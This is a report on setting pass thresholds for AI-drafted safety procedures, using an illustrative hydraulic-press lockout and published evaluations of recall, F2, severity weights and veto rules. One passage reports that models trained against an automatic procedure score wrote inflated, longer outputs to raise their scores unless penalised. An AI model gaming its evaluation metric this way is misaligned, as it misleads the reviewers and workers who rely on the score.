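# Setting accuracy thresholds for AI-drafted safety-critical procedures

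## What is being decided when an AI-drafted safety procedure passes or fails?

A safety-critical procedure is a written set of instructions for a task in which a missing or wrong step can injure or kill someone. Hospitals, chemical works, airlines and machine shops depend on such procedures. Some organisations now use language models, the kind of AI that generates text, to write the first version. In this report, "draft" means that version before a human has corrected or approved it. Automated tests can score drafts against versions that experts have approved. Someone then has to decide what score a draft needs and what a draft with that score can be used for.

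### Lockout/tagout

Lockout/tagout is a way to make sure that machines are properly shut off and cannot start during maintenance (Texas Department of Insurance, *Lockout/Tagout Fact Sheet*, 2021). A worker turns off the switch or valve that feeds the machine, puts a personal padlock on it so that nobody else can turn it back on, and attaches a warning tag.

The danger comes from hazardous energy, meaning any energy that could hurt the person doing the work. Ulonia's *OSHA Lockout-Tagout Requirements Summary*, an unofficial guide, lists mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, chemical, thermal and gravitational energy as well as electrical. For example, a heavy suspended part can crush a hand even when the power is disconnected.

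In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates machine servicing under 29 CFR 1910.147. The rule's central requirement, according to an OSHA enforcement directive published by the North Carolina Department of Labor, is that where an unexpected start-up or a release of stored energy could cause injury, the employer must isolate the machine from its energy source and make it inoperative before servicing begins. *LOTO Procedure Drift*, a May 2026 article by Nugent, a chemical engineer who co-founded a lockout software company, cites an OSHA estimate that proper compliance prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year.

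The rule also covers written procedures. A written procedure must identify the specific types of energy to control, according to an older OSHA instruction to inspectors. If it serves several machines, it must identify them at least by type and location. Oregon OSHA, the state regulator, adds that procedures should set out clearly and specifically the steps employees must take. An employer may write one generic procedure and supplement it with placards that give the critical details of each machine. The employer may go without a written procedure only where a machine meets all eight conditions of an exception. An authorised employee other than the one using the procedure must inspect it at least once a year.

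*Simple Lockout Procedure* (2026), from the US accelerator physics laboratory SLAC, shows what a finished procedure looks like. It has twelve steps for locking a machine out and five for returning it to service. The worker gets permission from the person in charge of the equipment, warns everyone affected, finds the energy source, stops the machine in the normal way, isolates it, and applies the lock and tag. The worker then releases or restrains any energy still in the machine and tries to start it with its ordinary controls. If it starts, the isolation has failed. SLAC permits this short form only for machines with a single energy source and no potential for stored energy. Anything more complicated needs a procedure for that equipment or a group lockout procedure.

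A hydraulic press is more complicated. It squeezes metal between a fixed bed and a moving ram, and OSHA's directive warns that when workers reach into that space, the ram can drop under its own weight, a component can fail, or a colleague can activate the press. The directive calls for safety blocks or a slide lock to hold the ram, and for a lock on the electrical disconnect if re-energising the press would be a hazard.

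This section uses an invented press as its running example, and all figures for it are illustrative. A correct lockout procedure for this press contains 20 required items, each a step, a warning or a value. Fifteen are items such as the location of the press, the name of the person to contact and the wording of the tag. The other five are critical items, meaning that omitting any one of them, or getting it wrong, could by itself lead to serious injury or death.

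| Critical item (illustrative) | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Lock the electrical disconnect | Someone restores power and the press starts |
| Lock the hydraulic supply valve | Fluid under pressure reaches the press from outside |
| Bleed the accumulator, a vessel that stores fluid under pressure | Stored pressure moves the ram after the pump has stopped |
| Block the raised ram | The ram falls |
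| Test that the press cannot start | A mistake in the isolation stays hidden until someone is inside |

### From source documents to the machine

Suppose the site wants an AI draft for this press. An engineer gathers the source documents: the manufacturer's manual, the electrical and hydraulic drawings, the site's lockout rules, and perhaps the procedure for a similar machine. The model turns these into a draft. A technician takes the draft to the press, checks each valve and switch against the text, and edits it. A reviewer authorized to approve procedures reads the edited version and signs it. The worker who opens the press sees only the signed version and cannot tell what was omitted in the earlier steps.

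Errors can enter at any of these points, including before the model starts writing. Nugent describes how a plant replaces a motor or reroutes an air line over a weekend without updating the lockout procedure. Workers who follow the old procedure then carry out an incomplete isolation that "looks compliant on paper". Nugent sells a remedy for this problem, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that works from an outdated hydraulic drawing can produce a well-written draft that accurately reflects the drawing but is dangerous to follow.

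The human stages can fail too. In training slides from August 2026, Michigan Tech warns that understaffed teams tend to rely too much on an AI draft's grammar and layout when they review it. It describes the dangerous drafts as 80% correct but missing the 20% of precise controls that keep people alive. Those percentages are illustrative rather than measured, but a hurried reviewer might sign a draft like that.

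An automated score measures the quality of a draft after the model has finished it and before the technician starts work on it. The danger to the worker depends on that quality and on how much the technician and the reviewer correct.

### Scores and wrong decisions

Scoring requires something to compare the draft with. That is the reference procedure, a version that experts have approved, which assessors break down into its required items. A required item that the draft lacks is an omission. Two common scores then follow:

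item recall = required items present in the draft ÷ required items in the reference procedure

precision = statements in the draft that are correct and belong there ÷ all statements in the draft

If a draft for the press leaves out 2 of the 20 items, its item recall falls to 90%. If 18 of its 24 statements are correct and belong there, its precision is 75%. The other six lower precision because they are wrong or out of place. They might include a wrong pressure value or a step for an air line that this press does not have.

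The threshold is the score a draft must reach for a "go" decision. Any threshold allows two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a "go" for a draft that should have been stopped, and a false fail is a "no go" for a draft that was fit to proceed. Identifying either mistake requires a standard of fitness separate from the score. Suppose the site considers a draft fit for ordinary review if all five critical items are present and correct, and sets the threshold at 90% recall. A draft with 19 of 20 items passes at 95%, but if the missing item is the block under the ram, that is a false pass. Another draft has 17 items and fails at 85%. It lacks only the press's location, the contact's name and the tag wording, which the technician could add in a few minutes. This is a false fail because the draft has all five critical items correct.

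### Releasing a system and releasing a draft

Two decisions can depend on an accuracy threshold. System release is the decision to allow the use of an AI drafting tool for a class of procedures, such as lockout for all the hydraulic presses on a site. Draft release is the decision to let one draft go forward.

For system release, assessors run the tool on machines that already have reference procedures, score the drafts, and use the results to predict the quality of future drafts. They are judging an error rate, so a false pass can affect many procedures. If the tool gets a critical item wrong or omits it in 3% of its drafts, and the site has 400 machines (both figures illustrative), reviewers will receive about 12 drafts with a potentially lethal fault, mixed in with 388 that have none. Reviewers may catch all 12, but the site now depends on them to do so and may not know it.

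A false fail at this level sends everyone back to writing procedures by hand. How much harm that does depends on how well they were doing it before. Year after year, the provision of the lockout rule that inspectors cite most often is the requirement for documented procedures, according to Reliamag's *Lockout/Tagout Reference*. If a sound tool would have helped a site write procedures it lacks, refusing the tool leaves some workers with poor instructions or none. Citation counts cannot show that AI drafts would fill the gap, but they are a good reason not to assume that refusal is harmless.

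The decision to release a draft concerns one document and one machine. A false pass may put one crew under an unblocked ram if nobody notices the error later. A false fail usually takes up a few hours of a technician's time. The evidence also differs, because a new draft normally has no reference procedure. A site that already had an expert-approved version would have little need of the draft. Without a list of required items, nobody can calculate what share of them the draft includes, so the decision at this stage has to rest on human judgement or on an estimate of the true score.

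In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, the US Food and Drug Administration told a Michigan manufacturer that it had broken the rules by failing to review documents from AI agents. The firm had used the agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. When inspectors pointed out that it had skipped process validation, which the law requires before distribution, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned it. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output. This requirement applies to each document, and the letter sets no accuracy figure that would allow the tool's output to be used unread.

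### AI-written procedures in 2026

The Purolea case concerns drugs, but similar problems have arisen in workplace safety. Canadian Occupational Safety's *The AI Already at Work in Canadian Workplaces* describes AI drafting safety policies and training content, sometimes by the employer's choice and sometimes because staff paste material into consumer chatbots without their managers' knowledge. The aircraft maker Bombardier is running a pilot that uses AI for lockout. A survey has also asked workers about errors in AI safety documents.

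WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, issued an advisory about AI-generated documents. *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (Canadian HR Reporter, 11 September 2026) reports that the regulator had seen documents that referred to the laws of other provinces or to US safety standards. Some content was inaccurate or incomplete. Some documents left out workplace-specific hazards or procedures that the employer had to include, and some raised privacy and confidentiality concerns.

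Citing the wrong province's law lowers a draft's precision, and omitting a hazard lowers its recall, but only if the reference procedure includes that hazard. A reference that experts wrote for a typical machine would omit it too. The article lists kinds of error but not their rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI drafts go wrong. WorkSafeNB told employers to review and verify AI content before putting it into practice, but did not forbid using AI. It also reminded employers that they remain responsible for having procedures that comply with the law and reflect their own workplace's hazards.

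US nuclear plants have adopted AI mainly to find information. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI during the year and that most did. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the startup Atomic Canyon developed its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with three industry bodies and launched it across the fleet in August. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two functions, neither of which is drafting procedures: staff can query a library of regulatory guides and industry standards in plain language, and they can search records of past operating experience.

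The company's earlier tool, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, has a similar role. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported plans for it to search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports. Zawalick, of the plant's operator, likened it to a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker".

A third NIVA function, for troubleshooting, was still in development in August, with a pilot planned for later in the year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it should guide operators through equipment problems step by step, citing plant records for each step. Its output would be much closer to a procedure than a search result is.

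Another supplier, the startup Nuclearn, already goes further. In *Working smarter in nuclear*, a Nuclear Engineering International interview with its founders, chief executive Brad Fox lists "write and validate procedures" first among customers' uses of its software, but does not specify which procedures. Co-founder Jerrold Vincent says that people verify, edit and review the output before submission. He also says that the AI "doesn't hallucinate", meaning that it does not invent content, because it draws on verified documents. That claim is a seller's assurance, and it covers only invented content, whereas a draft made up entirely of genuine excerpts can still omit the step that blocks the ram.

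A maintenance procedure affects equipment through the people who follow it. The statement in *IEEE Spectrum*'s article, as quoted by Slashdot, that the Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations" is therefore true only of direct control. Fox says that one customer team halved its procedure preparation time with the company's assistant, but the interview gives no figure for how many required steps the drafts left out.

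## What does a recall score measure, and what does it miss?

Calculating recall requires a rule for deciding whether a piece of the reference procedure is present in the draft. Early scores compared words, later ones compared numerical representations of words, and item recall compares entries on a checklist. The same draft can get three quite different recall figures, so a cutoff of 90% means little unless readers know which kind of recall it applies to.

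### Comparing words

ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin introduced in 2004 for judging automatic summaries, counts matching words. ROUGE-1 recall is the fraction of words in the reference that also occur in the draft. ROUGE-2 recall is the same fraction for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L, as *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes it, is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the reference.

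Suppose the reference procedure for the press contains "Close and lock the hydraulic supply valve", and a draft has "Open and lock the hydraulic supply valve". Six of the seven words match, so ROUGE-1 recall is 86%, although a worker who followed the draft would lock the valve in the position that feeds the press. Another draft has the correct instruction "Shut off the oil inlet and padlock it", but it shares only "and" and "the" with the reference and scores 29%. Its ROUGE-L recall is 14%, because those two words come in the opposite order.

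BERTScore was an attempt to fix this. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which older scores preferred "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore runs both texts through BERT, an early language model, which turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. For each word of the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the draft, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the measure of similarity. It then averages these best matches:

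BERTScore recall = sum of the best similarity for each reference word ÷ number of reference words

Starting from the words of the draft instead gives BERTScore precision.

BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than older scores did on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. That is good evidence for using it to rank systems, but a go or no-go decision also needs a number with a fixed meaning. Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored a million pairs of unrelated sentences, took the average, b, and rescaled each recall value R to (R − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b were 0.85 (an illustrative value), a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but a cutoff chosen on one scale must be converted before it is used on the other.

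Neither number is a share of steps. "Open" and "close" occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors, so the draft with the open valve would probably still score well. BERTScore can also give more weight to rare words, but rarity is a poor guide to danger. If "lock" appeared in every sentence of a set of lockout procedures, its weight would be close to zero.

In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) compared scores of this kind with clinicians' judgement. They wrote 96 questions that a ward doctor might ask about a London hospital's acute care guidelines, and had GPT-OSS-120B answer them by selecting text from the guidelines. With one method, LINES, the model listed the numbers of all relevant lines, including doubtful ones. With the other, Safety, it chose the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and covered anything safety-critical. Three clinicians rated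 the answers against the guidelines without seeing the reference answers used for the automatic scores.

| Result over 96 questions | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Word recall | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average answer length | 109 words | 45 words |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Word recall ranks the two methods in the same order as the clinicians' omission ratings, but ROUGE-L reverses that order. Anyone choosing by ROUGE-L would have picked the method that left out something major in 16 of 96 answers. Ive and colleagues describe their ROUGE-L as a kind of sentence-level recall, but its values are within about a point of the F1 scores they report, which combine recall with precision. The extra length of the LINES answers therefore probably lowered their ROUGE-L score. The formula behind a score called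 "recall" is worth checking before setting a threshold on it.

Both methods included an instruction to use only guideline text, so made-up content was not the main problem with the Safety answers. One answer, on treating pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), left out the cardiology follow-up and the stomach-protecting drug that should accompany the treatment.

The comparison covers only two methods, and the three raters were co-authors of the paper. It can't show how closely word recall follows expert opinion from one answer to the next. Word recall also depends on the wording of the reference answers. For the London hospital, these were lines selected from the guidelines. For a second set of guidelines, mostly on cancer care, clinicians wrote the answers in their own words, and the word recall of LINES fell to 0.57. Those guidelines were about four times as long, so the wording may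 be only part of the reason.

### Counting required items

To score item recall, a grader marks each required item as present or absent, however the draft phrases it. For the press, a draft that says "padlock the oil inlet shut" gets full credit for the supply valve item.

The experts who write the list still have to decide how finely to divide the procedure. A draft for the press that lacks only the block under the ram scores 95%, but it would score 97.5% if someone split the administrative items to bring the list to 40 entries. The experts also need a rule for what counts as present. "Isolate all energy sources" might earn credit for both the electrical disconnect and the supply valve, or for neither. The strict rule, which gives no credit, is safer in a lockout procedure because a worker who doesn't know about the second source will not look for it.

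A draft can also reach high recall by including everything, so assessors often combine recall with precision. The usual formula is F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 the two count equally, which gives the F1 score. A larger β gives recall more weight. F2, with β = 2, is a common choice where omissions are worse than additions. In terms of counts, it works out as:

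F2 = 5 × items present ÷ (5 × items present + 4 × omissions + wrong additions)

One omission therefore weighs as much as four wrong additions. For example, suppose one draft for the press has 19 of the 20 items and 5 wrong additions (all figures are illustrative). Its recall is 0.95, its precision is 19 ÷ 24, or 0.792, and its F2 is 95 ÷ 104, or 0.913. A shorter draft has 18 of the items and no wrong additions, so its F2 is 90 ÷ 98, or 0.918. The shorter draft scores higher even though it omits two items and the longer one omits only one. With a cutoff of 0.915, the shorter draft would pass and the longer one would fail.

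Setting β to 3 reverses the order, so the longer draft scores 0.931 and the shorter one 0.909. But no value of β distinguishes the missing block under the ram from a missing contact name, because β sets how much all omissions count, regardless of their severity.

The trade-off between recall and precision is large in practice. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, studied it in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use to find control actions that could make a system hazardous. An analyst first lists the system's components, such as sensors and actuators, and then works through how each combination could go wrong. If a component is missing from the list, the analyst won't examine any of the combinations that include it. Chen and Fleming had four language models extract components from 100 patents, using a framework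 they call EVE. EVE gives the model the same request in up to four different wordings, pools the answers, and has the model vote on whether each candidate belongs.

| Stage (average over models) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Four prompts, answers pooled | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four prompts, then four rounds of validation | 81.4% | 73.8% |

Validation removed most of the wrong candidates, but also a good many correct ones. Based on these averages, it raised F2 from about 0.49 to about 0.80, while the share of components missing from the list rose from 8% to 19%. An organisation that tuned its tool to maximise F2 would accept that trade-off, even though F2 is supposed to favour recall. If people will use the list to find hazards, the longer, messier version from before validation may be the better starting point, provided someone has time to clean it up.

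In discussing limitations, Chen and Fleming cite the peak recall of 92% together with the precision of 73.8%, but no single stage reached both. They judge the results not good enough for safety-critical work. The models they used, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may well do better on both measures.

### From average recall to complete procedures

An average recall of 99% can still leave many drafts incomplete, and the safety of the worker at the press depends on whether one particular draft is complete. Suppose each required item is present with probability 0.99, independently of the others. All 20 items are then present in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of drafts, so almost one draft in five lacks at least one item. All five critical items are present in 0.99⁵, or 95%, of drafts, so about one draft in twenty has a potentially lethal gap. At a site with 400 such machines, that would be about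 20 drafts.

| Chance that each item is present (illustrative) | Drafts with all 5 critical items | Drafts with all 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The site can also use this calculation to set a target for each item. If it wants all five critical items in 99.9% of drafts, each must be present with a probability of 0.9998, the fifth root of 0.999. The model can then omit the block under the ram in no more than one in 5,000 drafts.

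Real omissions are rarely independent. A model that misses the hydraulic drawing may leave out the supply valve, the accumulator and the ram block together. Suppose each of five critical items is present in 99% of drafts. If the omissions always coincide, only 1% of drafts are faulty, but each of those lacks all five items. If no draft has more than one omission, 5% are faulty. If omissions are independent, 4.9% are faulty, which is close to the worst case. For the same recall, clustered omissions therefore produce fewer faulty drafts, with more items missing from each.

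Omissions that cluster on particular items are more worrying. Average recall of 99% over 20 items means one omission for every five drafts. That average could mean that every omission is the contact's name and no draft lacks a critical item, or that every omission is the ram block, which is then missing from 20% of drafts. Omissions can also cluster on particular machines. If the model omits accumulators only on an unusual type of press, the workers on that press face a much higher risk than the site average suggests.

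Chen and Fleming argue that using several prompts should shrink omissions exponentially, because a component goes missing only if every prompt misses it. Their results fit this prediction for two prompts but not for four. One prompt missed 34.4% of components. If prompts failed independently, two would find 88.1% between them and four would find 98.6%. In practice, two found 87.8%, but four found only 92.1%. The share still missing after four prompts was more than five times what independence predicts, presumably because some components are hard to spot however the question is worded. Running a drafting model several times and merging the results should therefore help with occasional omissions, but much less with steps the model tends to miss every time.

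A useful test report therefore gives the share of test drafts in which every critical item is present and correct, and the miss rate for each critical item. It can also include average recall, but not as a substitute for these figures.

### Faults that leave recall at 100%

A draft procedure for the press can contain all 20 items and still kill someone if the steps are in the wrong order. For example, it might tell the worker to reach in and remove the damaged part before blocking the ram. Item recall doesn't measure order, so this draft would still score 100%.

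Language models can include every step of a procedure and still put the steps in the wrong order. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests built from 6,885 procedures on the how-to site wikiHow. In one test, the model gets all the correct steps of a procedure, shuffled, and has to put them back in order, so recall is perfect by design. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the exact order of 63.0% of procedures. Its score was 86.8% on procedures with two steps and 33.1% on those with nine or more, though even on the long procedures its order was usually close to the reference. Some of the failures are harmless, since two steps can often be swapped without affecting the result, but in a lockout a single swap can be fatal.

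Finding a wrong step was also hard. When Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step with a plausible step from a related procedure, the best model identified the replacement in 71.1% of cases. Models that scored higher on these tests tended to write valid complete procedures more often, but a model could match another overall and still be much weaker on one test. Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote valid procedures at almost the same rate, but Command A picked the right missing step from four options in 59.1% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 24.9%.

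Whether a recall score reflects wrong values depends on the marking rules. Suppose a draft tells the worker to bleed the accumulator to 50 bar when the reference requires zero. If the grader checks only whether the draft mentions bleeding the accumulator, the item counts as present. The score will reflect the error if the item includes the required value and the grader counts a wrong value as a miss.

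Recall also stays the same when a draft adds a dangerous instruction. Suppose the draft has all 20 items plus a sentence telling the worker to reopen the supply valve briefly to drain the line while someone is inside the press. Recall is 100%, precision is 20 ÷ 21, or 95%, and F2 is 0.99. The scores would be the same if the extra sentence were an irrelevant one about the canteen.

The reference may also be incomplete. If the experts forgot that the press has a second pump, a draft that omits the pump can still score 100% recall, while a draft that mentions it, perhaps because the model read the newer drawing, loses precision for adding something that isn't in the reference. No formula can correct this, so someone has to compare the reference with the machine.

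Reference procedures are imperfect even in published tests. When Rahmani and colleagues asked people to check 200 of theirs, 81.5% were judged correct by a majority, although subject experts had co-written nearly all of the source articles. The researchers may have added another problem when they had GPT-4.1 remove every step that was not strictly necessary for completing the task. That is reasonable for instructions on making cake flour, but in a press repair it could remove the step of placing a block under the ram, which protects the worker but is not needed to complete the repair.

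### Judging the procedure as a whole

A grader can catch some of these faults by asking whether the procedure would work. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) developed How2Score on this principle in *How2Everything*. They collected 351,000 procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 as a test, spread evenly over 14 topics from cooking to law. The model being tested receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps, and writes the procedure. A second language model then compares the result with the reference and lists any critical failures.

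Chang and colleagues define a critical failure as an omission, an extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or another deviation that prevents the goal or makes the instructions unusable. Harmless differences from the reference don't count. A single critical failure fails the procedure, and the model's overall score is the share of its procedures with none. Scoring complete procedures removes the averaging problem. The failures they found included missing actions, missing or wrong values such as times and temperatures, unsafe actions, and steps that contradicted each other. In one example, the model left out a compulsory 30-day wait before selling a share in an apartment.

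Annotators found it hard to agree on these failures. In early trials, they either flagged every difference from the reference or overlooked real failures in smoothly written text. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.273. After better training and a qualification test, three annotators reached 0.593 on 200 examples. GPT-5's judgments matched the majority of the three in 83.0% of cases, slightly below the 84.7% to 88.5% for individual annotators compared with the others. To cut costs, Chang and colleagues trained a small judge model on GPT-5's judgments, and it matched the majority in 80.5% of cases.

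Those figures come from everyday tasks. Before annotation, the researchers removed examples that needed specialist knowledge, so the agreement rates provide little evidence about hydraulic presses. The test also included no procedure with more than 15 steps, and the number of steps was the strongest predictor of failure.

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, produced procedures without a critical failure 38.5% of the time, well below what high recall might suggest. Training it with How2Score as the reward raised this to 48.6%. Chang and colleagues had to add a length penalty during such training, because without one the models wrote procedures 34% to 53% longer than the references and their scores rose sharply. An organisation that tunes its drafting tool against an automatic score should expect a similar rise in length and scores.

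Rahmani and colleagues judged complete procedures for their wikiHow tasks by the same definition of critical failure, and stronger models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid procedure in 92.1% of cases, but its rate was 15.7 points lower on 214 procedures from articles written in 2026, after adjustment for topic and length. One possible reason is that the model saw the older articles during training, though the newer set also differs in other ways. Their judge agreed with human majorities in only 82.5% of cases, so a reported failure rate of 8% is rough.

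Chang and colleagues warn that How2Score is no substitute for expert review in safety-critical settings. For lockout, the definition of failure would also have to change. They define "critical" by whether the procedure achieves its goal, but an item is critical for the press if omitting it could seriously injure someone. If the goal is "replace the seal on the press", a draft without the ram block achieves it on most days. The goal would have to include keeping the ram still while anyone is inside. The judge's instructions need care too, because Rahmani and colleagues tell theirs to accept an omission when another step reasonably implies the missing action. A judge following that rule could count "make the press safe" as covering the block.

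## How can a score reflect the severity of errors?

Suppose the model writes two drafts for the press (all figures for the press are again illustrative). One omits only the revision date, and the other omits only the instruction to bleed the accumulator. Each contains 19 of the 20 required items, so both score 95% and pass a 90% cutoff, even though the missing date will delay someone by a few minutes and the missing accumulator step could kill a worker.

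Item recall is a compensatory score, which means good marks on some items can offset failure on others. In the second draft, the correct location, contact name and tag wording offset the failure on the accumulator item. Assessors can give severe errors more weight, set a separate threshold for each severity class, or fail any draft that contains a critical error.

### Weights, separate thresholds and vetoes

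With severity weights, each required item counts in proportion to the harm its absence could do:

weighted recall = total weight of the required items present ÷ total weight of all required items

If each critical item for the press has a weight of 5 and every other item a weight of 1, the weights add up to 40. The draft without the revision date scores 39 ÷ 40, or 97.5%. The draft without the accumulator step scores 35 ÷ 40, or 87.5%, and now fails the 90% cutoff.

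This score is still compensatory. A draft that lacks five administrative items also scores 87.5%, so the accumulator step counts the same as five items such as the tag wording. As with plain recall, the result also depends on the length of the list. If someone adds 40 minor items, the total weight rises to 80, and a draft that lacks only the accumulator step scores 93.8% and passes. Increasing the weight of critical items has a limited effect. With five critical items of equal weight, omitting one can never lower the score by more than 20 percentage points, so a draft that lacks only that item would pass an 80% cutoff whatever the weight.

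Separate thresholds for critical and other items avoid this trade. The site might require all 5 critical items and at least 12 of the other 15. The draft without the date passes with 5 and 14. The draft without the accumulator step fails with 4 and 15, because a full set of administrative items can't make up for a missing critical one. A draft with all 5 critical items but only 10 of the others also fails, which makes sense if repairing it would take longer than writing a new one.

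A veto rule fails a draft for any critical error, whatever its total score. On the two press drafts, it gives the same decisions as requiring all five critical items.

| Rule (illustrative) | Draft without revision date | Draft without accumulator step |
|---|---|---|
| Item recall, cutoff 90% | 95%: go | 95%: go |
| Weighted recall, critical items × 5, cutoff 90% | 97.5%: go | 87.5%: no go |
| Separate thresholds: all 5 critical, 12 of 15 others | 5 and 14: go | 4 and 15: no go |
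| Item recall, cutoff 90%, with veto | 95%: go | 95%, vetoed: no go |

A veto can also cover dangerous additions and steps in a dangerous order, which item recall doesn't register.

To decide whether to release the system, the site can set a limit on the critical-miss rate, which is the share of test drafts with a critical item missing or wrong, and a separate threshold for less serious items.

Assessors who grade risk on a scale can get a similar effect by keeping the worst grade instead of the average. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a set of safety checks for medical chatbots, does this for hallucinations. An AI agent grades each answer from 1 to 5 for false or unsupported facts and again for faulty reasoning, and the higher grade becomes the final score. An answer with grades of 5 and 1 gets a 5, whereas the average would be 3.

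### Weights and vetoes in translation

Translation assessors have long experience with severity weights. Many of them use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking errors in a translation and converting them into a score. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe its usual four levels. A neutral mark records a matter of preference. A minor error has a limited effect on how well the text serves its purpose, and a major error seriously affects understanding, reliability or use. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. The default penalties are 0, 1, 5 and 25 points. In its simplest form, the score is:

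MQM score = 100 − (penalty points ÷ number of words × 100)

Because the formula divides by length, a long enough text can pass despite a critical error. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might accept 28 penalty points per 1,000 words in technical help that users write for each other, but only 5 in a legal translation. A 1,000-word help text whose only error is critical would pass with 25 points. A 5,000-word legal translation with the same single error would also pass, because 25 points over 5,000 words is 5 per 1,000.

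A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators disliked this effect. The evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, although the formula allowed seven. Lommel and colleagues propose a non-linear score that becomes stricter as texts get longer. They also note that many quality systems fail a text for one critical error.

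Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same texts in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*. They had three AI models translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Half the passages came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two experts marked the errors in each of the 60 translations and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then converted the errors into scores using the 0, 1, 5 and 25 penalties.

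With a cutoff of 87, 48 translations passed on score alone. When the researchers also rejected any translation with a critical error, 39 passed. The other nine, nearly one in five, each contained an error that the experts considered serious enough to make the passage untrustworthy.

Raising the cutoff would have been a poor substitute for the veto. A cutoff of 95 would have stopped all nine of those translations, but also ten with no critical error. It would have caught all nine only because the passages were short. One critical error lowers the score of a 300-word translation by 8.3 points, but that of a 600-word translation by only 4.2, so an otherwise perfect 600-word translation would score 95.8 and pass. The researchers chose 87 and 95 after inspecting the scores, so the exact counts might not hold for new texts.

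Zainaldin and colleagues consider the veto appropriate for readers who can't check a translation against the Greek. They think the score alone may be better for experts who can spot and repair an isolated critical error. The worker at the press is like the reader without Greek. The technician and the reviewer are supposed to act as the experts, but they can do that only if they notice what the draft leaves out.

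### Caps within a weighted score: the York scheme

Some schemes combine weights with something close to a veto. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York examined one such scheme in detail, with an anaesthetist's help. Their example is assessing a patient's risks before surgery. For instance, if a patient has ever had the chemotherapy drug bleomycin, the high oxygen levels routine under anaesthesia can cause fatal lung damage, even years later. A clinic may miss this risk if it overlooks one line in the patient's record.

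In the York scheme, one AI agent plays the anaesthetist and writes a short risk brief. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist or a kidney doctor, and write briefs on the same patient. An adjudicator, also a language model, compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's and gives five sub-scores between 0 and 1.

| Part | Weight | What the adjudicator checks |
|---|---|---|
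| Coverage | 30% | Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist's brief contains |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the brief respects fixed safety rules, called quality gates |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Contradictions and vague statements |
| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether the most serious risks come first |
| Actionability | 10% | Whether the brief gives concrete actions and triggers for delay |

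The adjudicator multiplies each sub-score by its weight and adds the results to get a total out of 100. A total of 90 or more counts as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium, 40 to 69 as low, and below 40 as very low.

A quality gate might require doctors to delay surgery if the patient's potassium is above a certain level. If the evidence supports a gate and the anaesthetist's brief omits it, the critical-items sub-score can't exceed 0.40. After several major misses, the limit is 0.20. These caps look severe, but they have little effect on the total. With one major miss and full marks elsewhere, the total is:

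30 + (0.40 × 30) + 20 + 10 + 10 = 82

That is medium agreement. Several major misses would lower the score to 76, and a critical-items score of zero would still leave it at 70, which is also medium. So the weighted sum alone can't put an otherwise perfect brief in the low band, however many gates it misses.

A second cap does that. If the brief misses a major gate, the total can't exceed 69, the top of the low band, and the scheme sends the case to a human. For the press, the draft without the revision date would get 98.5 (coverage of 0.95 and full marks elsewhere). The draft without the accumulator step would get 80.5 before the overall cap and 69 after it. A site using such a scheme would need to record why a draft got 69, since a mediocre draft with no critical error could get the same total.

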